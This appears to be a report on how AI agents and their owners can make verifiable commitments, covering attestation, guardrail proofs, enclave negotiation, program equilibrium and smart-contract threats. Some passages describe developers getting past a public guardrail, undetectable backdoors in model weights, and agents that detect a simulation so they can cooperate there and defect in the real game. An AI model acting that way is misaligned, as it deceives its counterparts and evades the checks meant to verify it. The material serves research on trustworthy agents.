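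These proofs concern computations that have already taken place, so they can't show that the insurer will process the next claim. If the network uses random numbers, the insurer might also run it several times and present only the result it likes. The parties can prevent this by fixing the source of the random numbers beforehand.

### Deposits

A deposit leaves the owner free to cheat but makes cheating expensive, like the buyer's $5,000 bet in Schelling's house example. The owner locks money in a smart contract and loses it if somebody shows she broke the rules. In the method that Allen and colleagues call optimistic, she simply posts the result of a computation. The result becomes final after a set period unless another party who has also put down a deposit claims it is wrong.

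The contract can't repeat the whole computation to settle the dispute, so the two parties narrow the dispute to a single step. Each has committed to a record of the computer's memory after every step. They first compare their records at the halfway point. If these agree, the error must be in the second half; otherwise it must be in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until they reach a step where they agree about the memory before it but not after it, which takes about 20 rounds for a computation with a million steps. The contract then carries out that step itself and takes the deposit of whoever was wrong.

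Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, use disputes of this kind. The method is harder to apply to neural networks because two honest computers can get slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. One solution is to prescribe the order. Another, called TAO, accepts small differences up to a set limit for each type of operation.

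The less likely cheating is to be detected, the larger the deposit needed to deter it. Suppose the owner would gain $1,000 by cheating, but would lose both this gain and her deposit if caught. If the chance of detection is q, the deposit must be more than $1,000 × (1 − q)/q. When the chance is 90 percent, $112 is enough, but when it is 10 percent, the deposit must exceed $9,000. Someone with access to the inputs must also bother to check the results.

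### Knowing the code without knowing what it will do

A traveller who reads the insurer's short program can predict what it will do when her flight is late. A neural network is harder to predict this way. The code that runs it is also fairly short, but it mostly multiplies and adds, and the network's behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read like ordinary code. An attestation can confirm every weight without showing whether the network will keep a promise.

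Discussing proposals to record AI models on blockchains, Allen and colleagues argue that a hash of the weights lets users check that they have the authentic model but is poor evidence that the model is trustworthy. Even someone who has the weights has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Developers often publish a model card with information about a model's training and test results, but the card doesn't prove that the model in use is the one described.

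Leskelä considers whether a much more capable system could arbitrate by reading the intentions of AI systems that can't understand one another. She doubts that extra ability alone would be enough. Biologists, whose own brains have billions of neurons, have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain most of what it does. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on a system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. An agent could also redesign itself to be easy to read, but others would then have to check that it hadn't first changed its surroundings, for example by leaving instructions for another program.

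The owner of a neural network can put it inside a wrapper, a short ordinary program that controls what the network can do. If the wrapper blocks every payment above $500 and holds the only key to the account, the network can't make a larger payment, whatever it outputs. The wrapper removes options from the agent's strategy set. Often the other side only has to read the wrapper and verify that it is running, without predicting what the network will do. A wrapper works well for limits that a few lines of code can express exactly, such as an amount, a date or a list of permitted recipients. A rule like "negotiate honestly" is harder to enforce this way, because checking it would require another neural network.

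Wrappers also let an owner keep her agent's code private. She can publish the wrapper and then load the private agent into it. The attestation covers the wrapper, including the limits it places on the agent.

She could also let an auditor read the private code, compile it and publish a report that contains the program's hash. Customers can compare this hash with the measurement in each attestation without seeing the code. They have to trust the auditor's judgment, and the report stops applying when the owner changes the program, because the hash changes too. Jin and colleagues mention a 2025 system called attestable audits, which lets users verify that the model they are talking to has passed a particular set of tests. In ZkAudit, a developer commits to the training data and weights, and auditors can later request the result of a calculation on them, together with a zero-knowledge proof that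 it is correct. In both systems, the evidence is only as informative as the chosen tests or calculations.

### Proof of a guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a system of this type, Proof-of-Guardrail, for AI agents that talk to the public. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Users normally can't verify a developer's claim to use one. In this system, a public wrapper containing the guardrail runs in an enclave and controls the developer's private agent. Users can request an attestation that a given answer came from this wrapper.

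The test agents used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5.1 as the language model and an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, checked for unsafe content, and the other, Loki, checked factual claims by searching the web. Jin and colleagues first tried to cheat by altering the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. The verification procedure detected every change.

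On the content-safety test, producing an answer and running the guardrail took about 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds outside the enclave. Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger rented computer, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18 times as much.

The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail can miss unsafe content, so an unsafe answer can come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81 percent of the false answers.

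Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test her own copy until she finds harmful answers that get through. Her private agent might also run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only written instructions for the language model, not executable code. They also recommend that users demand proofs for guardrails that the research community has tested, since most users can't judge a guardrail themselves.

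In the test system, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 both ran on outside companies' computers, and the wrapper contacted them over the internet. The attestation shows that the wrapper sent its requests to the right services, but users have to trust those services to run the models they advertise.

### A program that can forget

Unlike a person, software can be bound to forget what it has learned. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to explain it before a buyer will pay, but once the buyer understands it, he can use it without paying. Even if he promises to forget it should they not reach a deal, he can't keep that promise. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution in which an AI agent represents each side and both agents run inside an enclave.

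The buyer gives his agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives hers the details of the invention. Her agent explains the invention to his, and they bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either agent withdraws or time runs out, the enclave deletes the session. The buyer thus gives up the option of using the idea without paying, and the inventor can check this through attestation before she reveals anything.

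Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could make $400,000 from it on her own. Without the enclave, she reveals nothing and makes $400,000, while the buyer gets nothing. Stephenson and colleagues assume that, with the enclave, the agents split the additional $600,000 equally, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the buyer $300,000. Each is $300,000 better off because the buyer is restricted. In general, if the inventor could capture a share α of the value on her own, she receives (1 + α)/2 of it with the enclave.

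This program does fairly well on all four questions. It is short, and attestation shows that it is running. It controls both the invention and the payment, and if someone shuts it down, the invention stays secret. The buyer still learns whether his agent made a deal, which tells him a little about the invention. The agents could also misjudge the invention's value, but Stephenson and colleagues find that a cap on the buyer's budget and a minimum price for the inventor preserve most of the gains.

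The most serious risk is that somebody breaks into the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that nobody can reconstruct it without breaking into at least k of them. If p is the chance of detecting each break-in and C is the penalty, the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to

k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $1 million and a detection chance of one half, one enclave can protect a secret worth $1 million, and three can protect one worth $21 million. If the invention is worth more, the inventor reveals only part of it. These amounts depend heavily on the chance of detection. At 5 percent, three enclaves protect only $500,000. The attacks of autumn 2025 make a low chance of detection more plausible for providers who have physical possession of the machines. The formula also treats the break-ins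 as independent, although one method may work on several makers' chips.

The inventor's agent also has to recognize when it is safe to disclose the invention. A language model can't inspect the computer it runs on, so its only evidence about its surroundings is its input. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question, with ten inventions and five attempts at each. The test used no real enclave and simulated attestation with a tool that returned "true" or "false". Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

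| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation succeeds | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation fails | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation, but they reacted very differently to a successful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed 71 percent less than when it had only been told it was in an enclave. On average, a bare claim raised disclosure by much more than a successful attestation then added, so a dishonest buyer could gain something just by lying. It would be safer for ordinary code to check the signature and give the model the secret only if the check succeeds. Even then, the model might say too little for the inventor to make a sale.

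### Attested agents in 2026

The hardware for attested agents is widely available. Nvidia released confidential computing for its H100 graphics processor in June 2024 and has since extended it to newer chips. Allen and colleagues list Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud among the companies that sell access to AI models running in enclaves, while Microsoft offers a preview version. Enclaves are already common in the blockchain business, where they help assemble nearly half of all Ethereum blocks.

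Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research company IDC, in which 18 percent of organizations used confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it. These figures cover all uses, such as protecting medical or financial data, and don't measure how many AI agents can prove to an outsider what they are running. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as having their own identity, while 45.6 percent have them use shared access keys. Someone who deals with an agent that uses a shared key may not be able to tell which program contacted them.

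Proof-of-Guardrail exists as a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, and Bottazzi and Park had to simulate the enclave in their test of forgetful negotiators. Forough and colleagues conclude that parts of the technology are ready for specific uses, but that no established system yet protects an agent from end to end. An agent's language model may run in an enclave while its stored memories, its tools and the services it contacts remain outside. If the agent delegates work to other agents, each of them needs its own attestation, and researchers have not yet worked out how to combine the attestations into evidence about the whole chain.

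## Programs that decide by reading the other program

When players take turns in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one enforceable promise is enough for cooperation. If they move simultaneously, both have to promise, and the promises can become circular. For example, if each promises to cooperate only if the other does, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. Writing the promises as programs forces a choice, because a program that reads another program still has to output an action.

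In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs Cooperate or Defect, and the players get the payoffs from the original table. A program that never finishes counts as defecting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. In this model, the code each program reads is always the code that runs, which attestation and smart contracts are meant to guarantee in practice.

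Conitzer and Oesterheld point out two problems with the obvious program, which predicts the opponent's action and plays the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is always to defect, so two such programs would both defect. And if each program makes its prediction by running the other, neither ever finishes.

### Cooperating only with copies

In 1984, Preston McAfee found a program that works. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard found it again in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) also used it, as did Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), who defined program equilibrium.

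If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1, so she has no reason to deviate. The same is true of player 2. The program needs its own text for the comparison. Either the rules of the game supply it, or the programmer writes a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

This equilibrium is fragile because both players must submit exactly the same text. If player 2 renames one variable in the program, both programs defect. Comparing compiled files would remove some such differences, but not those caused by using a different programming language. The two charitable funds that can give to the climate or clean their own streets might each need code specific to their causes, in which case their programs could never match.

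Copy-matching has the advantage of requiring only the other program's hash, which an attestation provides, and no analysis of how that program works, so it works even for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

A more tolerant program would examine what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. One such program is DupocBot, which did well in the experiments on partial transparency. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It does this in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), which can also express statements about programs.

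The idea comes from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. Mihály Bárász and five co-authors published a paper on it in 2014. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by LaVictoire, one of the co-authors, traces that paper to a workshop in April 2013. Their program had no limit on the length of the proofs it considered, so no real computer could run it. In 2019, Andrew Critch extended the result to programs that look only for proofs of up to k characters.

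*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies what happens when such programs meet. In its version, DupocBot searches all texts of up to k characters for a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

CupodBot's choice can depend on k, the maximum length in characters of the proofs it looks for. With k = 10, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof that DefectBot defects, and so it defects too.

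If the formal system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a player facing DupocBot can get at most 3. Two copies of DupocBot are therefore in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other, but it is not obvious that they do. The first copy cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 percent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both copies would defect.

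Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C. Here C is the statement that both copies cooperate. The system can prove the "if" statement from the code, because each copy would find any short enough proof of C and then cooperate.

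Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then both copies cooperate." The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
2. L says that if it is provable, both copies cooperate. The system can combine this with the result of step 1 to prove that both copies cooperate.
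3. Each copy finds that proof and cooperates.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, both copies cooperate. This is exactly what L says, so L is now proved.
5. Since L is provable, both copies cooperate, by steps 1 to 3.

The programs avoid an infinite chain of predictions because neither one runs the other. Each searches instead for a finite proof, and self-reference within the proof replaces the chain. Critch showed that this proof fits within the length limit. Its length depends on k mainly because it has to include the number k, which takes only a few digits, so for large k the limit grows much faster than the proof.

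The same argument can't show that both copies defect. A proof of defection would make DupocBot defect only if there were no proof of cooperation. To rule out a proof of cooperation, the system would have to prove its own consistency, meaning that it never proves contradictory statements. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do this. Such a system can prove that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, but that proof may be too long for the programs to find.

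Critch and colleagues also show that cooperation doesn't require certainty. If each program cooperates with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or at least 90 percent when q = 0.95.

### Surprising pairings

Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems kinder than DupocBot. CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But when it plays a copy of itself, a proof that both will defect would make both defect, and by Löb's theorem they therefore do.

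Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for organizations that are about to open their internal rules to each other. A policy of cooperating unless the other side turns out to be hostile may work while neither can see much, but fail once both can see everything. They recommend that, before opening their rules, organizations adopt a policy of cooperating once the other side's cooperation is clear. The analogy is loose, since a board of directors doesn't search through proofs. The mathematics shows only that an expectation of hostility can fulfil itself, not that a real board would form one.

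Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Against an exact copy, this statement is trivially true because both programs perform the same calculation. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot, and no opponent can exploit it.

DIMCID defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program when k is large, although Critch and colleagues had set an easy exercise to show that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID will defect quickly yields a proof of the statement DIMCID searches for. Finding that proof makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. CIMCIC avoids this problem because a proof that it would defect would make it cooperate, so a system that proves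 only true statements can't contain such a proof.

These mistakes matter for program equilibrium, which assumes that players know what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat designers as being in equilibrium when they can't predict the result of a single match.

### What a proof checker confirmed

Critch and colleagues left open what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they meet. They suspected that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and considered an argument from symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so it seems they must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it would have to be the one that defects. But the swap doesn't change the proof checker inside the programs, so a statement about cooperation might have a short proof while the swapped statement has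 only a long one.

Duclaux and colleagues solved this by choosing a formal system that treats the two actions alike. It adds an axiom to Peano arithmetic stating that one action is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. Swapping the actions in any proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. With this system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates whatever the limit k, so in this report's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0. The result covers only this system, whereas Critch and colleagues had asked about a broader class.

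They checked this and their other results in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program verifies every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines over about two months. An invalid proof would fail the check, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust Lean, the ten definitions that state what the theorems are about, and an existing library of results in logic.

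About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Step 1 of the Löb argument needs this when proofs have a maximum length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, 69 have been settled. The other nine depend on the unsolved question of whether a proof that another search has failed can be short enough to find. A program that searches for a proof of its own defection illustrates the problem. It checks every proof up to a fixed length, cooperates if it finds one that it will defect, and defects otherwise. Any such proof within the limit would make itself false, so the search fails and the program defects. If a failed search could always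 be proved to have failed within the same limit, the program would find a proof that it defects. So at least some failures take more characters to prove than the search allowed.

Bárász and his co-authors designed PrudentBot to correct a weakness in DupocBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could defect and get 4. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent would cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, so it defects against CooperateBot. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must therefore prove that DupocBot's search would fail against DefectBot. If there is no limit on proof length, PrudentBot can find such proofs in a stronger formal system, and it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies.

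Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one, but it is unknown whether it keeps PrudentBot's main virtue. If proofs of failure are too long, the limited version defects against DupocBot, CIMCIC and even a copy of itself.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program called εGroundedFairBot that does this without looping forever. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's action.

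Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.01. The first copy will probably run the second, which will probably run the first again, and so on. Each run has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chance that it continues past n runs is 0.99 to the power n, which is 37 percent for 100 runs and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. The chance that it never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so both players' programs always cooperate, even though each contains a random element.

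To see whether a player could do better with another program, suppose she submits one that defects with probability q when it faces εGroundedFairBot. Her opponent's program runs hers with probability 1 − ε, and then defects if hers does, so it defects with probability q(1 − ε). As before, a player gains one point by defecting and loses three if the other defects. Her expected payoff is therefore

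3 + q − 3q(1 − ε) = 3 − q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below two thirds, defecting with any positive probability lowers her payoff. At exactly two thirds she is indifferent, and above that she should always defect. A larger ε makes the program faster but weakens the deterrent.

| ε | Average number of runs until the chain ends | Payoff to an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 |
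| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Unlike DupocBot, εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. Its payoff against DefectBot is 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

The calculation assumes that a program can't distinguish the real game from a simulation. In Oesterheld's model, it receives the same input in both cases. A real AI agent might detect a simulation because its bank account is fake or it has no internet connection. It could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, which would earn it 4.

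Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. He shows how the same approach turns strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for playing those games once.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, design simulation-based programs that can support many more outcomes than Oesterheld's. They can support even more if all the programs use the same random numbers. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that copy-matching can.

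### Programs of different kinds

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that DupocBot and εGroundedFairBot, which simulates its opponent, cooperate with each other. εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot, so it cooperates if DupocBot does. If there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. A proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates would therefore make εGroundedFairBot cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

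CIMCIC also cooperates with both. PrudentBot needs a small change. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so a PrudentBot that requires certain defection against DefectBot would defect against εGroundedFairBot. If PrudentBot requires only a 1 − ε probability of defection, all four programs cooperate with one another, and any two of them form an equilibrium. The copy-matching program defects against all four, and they defect against it.

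Oesterheld finds this reassuring, since players don't have to agree on a method beforehand. But for simplicity his proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length. Critch's work supports this simplification for DupocBot, but the Lean results show that the limit may matter a great deal for PrudentBot.

### Programs that keep secrets

So far, the players have known everything about the game except each other's choices. In many conflicts, one side also has private information, and revealing it can be dangerous. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study programs that reveal such information only to suitable counterparts.

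They adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. The territory is worth 1, and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so its expected payoff from a war is 0.6 or 0.2. Country 1 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the army is weak.

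If country 1 offers 0.6, country 2 accepts whether it is weak or strong, and country 1 keeps 0.4. If country 1 offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an average of 0.68. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer and risks a war that would leave both countries worse off than a fair split.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but it can't do so without also revealing a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. So it keeps the inspectors out.

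Now suppose each country submits a program. Country 2's program shares its information only if country 1's program will respond to proof of strength by offering 0.65 and leaving the weak point alone. If country 2 is strong, it gets 0.65 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, and country 1 gets 0.35 instead of 0.2. Country 1 learns nothing if it submits a program that would exploit the information.

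This is also circular, because each program's decision to disclose or cooperate depends on what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton first avoid this circularity with programs that check for particular counterparts, much like copy-matching. They then extend Oesterheld's method with a program that, with a small probability ε, discloses its information without checking. Otherwise it simulates the other programs and discloses if they also disclose and act as agreed. If one of several players deviates, the others can still share information among themselves and use it to punish the deviator.

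Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. Each program has to run at least two others, each of which runs two more, so the number of runs can grow faster than random stopping ends them. DiGiovanni and Clifton give all the programs a shared source of random numbers so that they stop simulating at the same time. The source doesn't reveal how deep in the simulation a program is, because a program that could detect this could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

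The program is slightly exploitable. A player who deviates can gain, provably, at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2 percent of that payoff if ε is 0.01 but 23 percent if ε is 0.1. The program can also, with low probability, punish a player who would have cooperated.

Showing someone a program may reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of the agents could meet in a secure box, read each other's full code there, and report only the agreed actions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. This resembles the enclave in which an inventor's agent and a buyer's agent negotiate.

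### What each method requires

| | Copy-matching | Proof | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs from the other program | Its hash | Code that it can prove things about | A copy that it can run |
| Computing cost | Almost none | Exponential in the length of the proof for a simple search | About 1/ε runs with two players |
| Response to a cooperative program with different code | Defects | Cooperates if it finds a proof | Cooperates |
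| What designers still have to arrange | The exact text | Code with short proofs about its behaviour | A way to run each other's programs, and shared random numbers for three or more players |

Researchers disagree about how much computation proofs require. Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient, while Critch and colleagues replied that a program searching for a proof doesn't have to try every text in alphabetical order. If two copies of DupocBot tried the known proof of their cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But a designer can put the right proof first only if she knows roughly what kind of program to expect, so some of the speed depends on the coordination that proofs were supposed to make unnecessary. Duclaux and colleagues considered a full search impractical and, instead of running the programs, proved what they would do.

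Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. For AI systems based on such networks, this may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Without a proof, DupocBot would defect even if the network would have cooperated. Simulation is more promising for these systems because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But each run of a large model costs money, and the owner has to hand over a working copy or let the other side run it in an enclave. Putting the decision to cooperate in a short wrapper around the network could make proofs possible. A proof about the wrapper would be enough if the network had no other way to act.

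Conitzer and Oesterheld are also concerned that program equilibrium explains which programs a rational designer might submit, but not how an AI agent could work out for itself that it should behave like εGroundedFairBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could learn parts of such programs, and cite 2021 work by Adrian Hutter that applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) to programs of this type.

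Designers also have to agree on what counts as cooperation. This is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the territorial dispute, when country 2 is strong, any share between 0.6 and 0.8 would give both countries at least as much as war. If one program accepts only 0.62 and the other only 0.78, the countries may still fight even though each program can read the other's code perfectly.

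## Threats written into self-executing contracts

A program that cooperates only with certain other programs can also be written to harm the rest. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) study how a game changes when players can deploy smart contracts that act for them.

### Contracts as cuts

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach start from an ordinary game tree and let a player deploy a contract before play begins. She could write infinitely many programs, but the other players only need to know which moves a program leaves her. Deploying a contract therefore amounts to removing branches from the tree at the points where she moves. Two programs that remove the same branches count as the same contract, and a program that removes none is equivalent to no contract.

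A cut must leave the player at least one move at each of her forks that play can still reach. If she can't tell two forks apart, it must remove the same moves from both. To solve the game, the analyst adds a fork at the top of the tree, with a branch for each possible cut leading to the trimmed game, and then uses backward induction.

In the coin game, player 1 can trigger the disaster or do nothing, whether player 2 hands over the coin or keeps it. In each case, a contract can remove either move or neither, so there are three options per case and nine possible contracts. Backward induction selects a contract that removes "do nothing" after player 2 keeps the coin.

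Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract always leads to the Stackelberg outcome with that player as leader. They consider only games without ties and pure strategies, so the model leaves out what a leader can gain by committing to choose among actions with set probabilities.

### Contracts that respond to other contracts

If player 2 can also deploy a contract, player 1 gains more from committing first. Her contract can read his before it acts, so she can restrict her own moves differently for each contract he might deploy. This leads to a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a response to every strategy the follower could adopt. If he deploys a contract she wants to deter, hers carries out the punishment she specified for it.

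No program can predict what every other program will do, but Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a player making a threat can avoid this problem by demanding one exact contract from the other player and punishing any other. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves use the same shortcut.

Committing first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that contracts that respond to others can support Pareto improvements in a game played only once, by imitating the strategies that players of a repeated game use to punish defection.

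### What the first player to commit can force

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm that finds every outcome the first player to commit can force when two players have contracts and everyone observes all moves. It starts at the end-points and works back to the top of the tree. In the simplified version for two players, with player 1 committing first, it has three rules:

1. At an end-point, she can force that outcome.
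2. At one of her own forks, she can force anything she could force in either branch. She can also force any other outcome below the fork that player 2 prefers to something she can force. She threatens him with the worse outcome unless his contract helps her reach the better one.
3. At one of his forks, she can force an outcome from one branch if she could force something worse for him in the other.

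The table applies these rules to the coin game.

| Point in the tree | Rule | Outcomes player 1 can force |
|---|---|---|
| Each end-point | 1 | The outcome at that end-point |
| Her fork after he hands over the coin | 2 | (1,0) and ruin |
| Her fork after he keeps the coin | 2 | (0,1) and ruin |
| His fork at the start | 3 | (1,0) and (0,1) |

At the start, she can force (1,0) by threatening ruin if he keeps the coin, or (0,1) by threatening ruin if he hands it over. She can't force ruin itself, because she has nothing worse to threaten on the other branch. She prefers (1,0) to (0,1), so she makes the first threat and gets the coin.

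Whichever player commits first gets the coin. If player 2 commits first, he can force only the outcome without the disaster at each of player 1's forks, because he can't threaten her with anything worse than ruin. At his own fork, he can then force either (1,0) or (0,1), and he chooses (0,1). To do this, he only needs a contract that removes his option to hand over the coin.

### How hard these threats are to foresee

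The algorithm is fast because it tracks outcomes instead of listing contracts. Its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of points in the tree times the number of end-points. Listing the contracts would be impractical in all but the smallest games. A player with 20 two-way choices that she can tell apart has about 3.5 billion possible contracts, and the number is larger still when her contract can depend on someone else's. In the coin game, player 1 has nine possible contracts if player 2 has none, but 81 if her contract can depend on player 2's.

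Outside simple cases, nobody knows a fast method for predicting which contracts rational players will deploy.

| Contracts | Do players observe every move? | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Easy |
| One or two | Yes | Easy, if contracts don't randomize |
| Three | Yes | Unknown; Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach conjecture that it is NP-complete |
| One, with three players | No | NP-complete |
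| Any number | Yes | PSPACE-hard |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove the result for one contract by turning a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to determine whether some combination of true and false inputs makes a circuit output "true". Player 1 sets each input by removing one of two moves, and the other two players' payoffs lead them to choose moves that follow the circuit's logic. Player 1 can get a payoff of 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to predict her best contract would also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

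These results concern the worst cases, so a particular threat may still be easy to find, and researchers worked out the attacks described below by hand. The difficulty favours attackers, because an attacker needs only one contract that works, while a designer who wants to be safe has to rule out every contract.

### Two ways to hold a payment

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can commit through contracts, regardless of the order in which they commit. The coin game isn't resilient. If there are two players and both observe every move, an analyst can test for resilience by running the algorithm twice, once with each player committing first. With more players, the test is hard in general.

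They apply the idea to two escrow mechanisms, which are smart contracts that hold a buyer's payment until the seller has delivered. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed the first in 2019 for digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of the file, and each side puts down a deposit. She then submits a file, which the buyer accepts or disputes. If he disputes it, the mechanism compares the file's hash with the published one, and whoever is at fault loses their deposit.

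Suppose the file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and each deposit is $20. Copying the file costs the seller nothing. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer accepts | Buyer disputes |
|---|---|---|
| **Right file** | 60, 40 | 60, 20 |
| **Wrong file** | 60, −60 | −20, 0 |

Without other contracts, the buyer accepts the right file and disputes the wrong one, so the seller submits the right one. But the seller can first deploy a contract that submits the wrong file unless the buyer has bound himself to dispute even the right one. The buyer then complies, because he loses his deposit but still gets 20, whereas he would get 0 if he refused.

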